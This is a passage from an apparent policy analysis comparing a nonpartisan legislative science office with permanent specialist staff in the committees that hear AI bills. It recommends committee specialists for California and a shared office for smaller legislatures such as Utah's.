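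A nonpartisan science office would serve every member, including those whose committees have no specialist. Salaries for five senior analysts would cost about $1.1 million, and support staff would add to that. Congress had such an office, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995. A state office could lose its funding the same way, and CCST's experience is not reassuring, since Alberts and colleagues say the state paid into the endowment partly because it had a budget surplus. An office that serves all members equally would also have to be careful about drafting or defending one member's bill, which is when Wiener most needed technical help.

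For California, one or two permanent specialist posts in the committees that hear AI bills seem the best value. Those committees can already demand amendments, so a specialist's objections would have influence, and the post would continue if a bill's author changed. A shared office makes more sense in a small legislature like Utah's, where no single committee is likely to see enough AI bills to keep a specialist busy.
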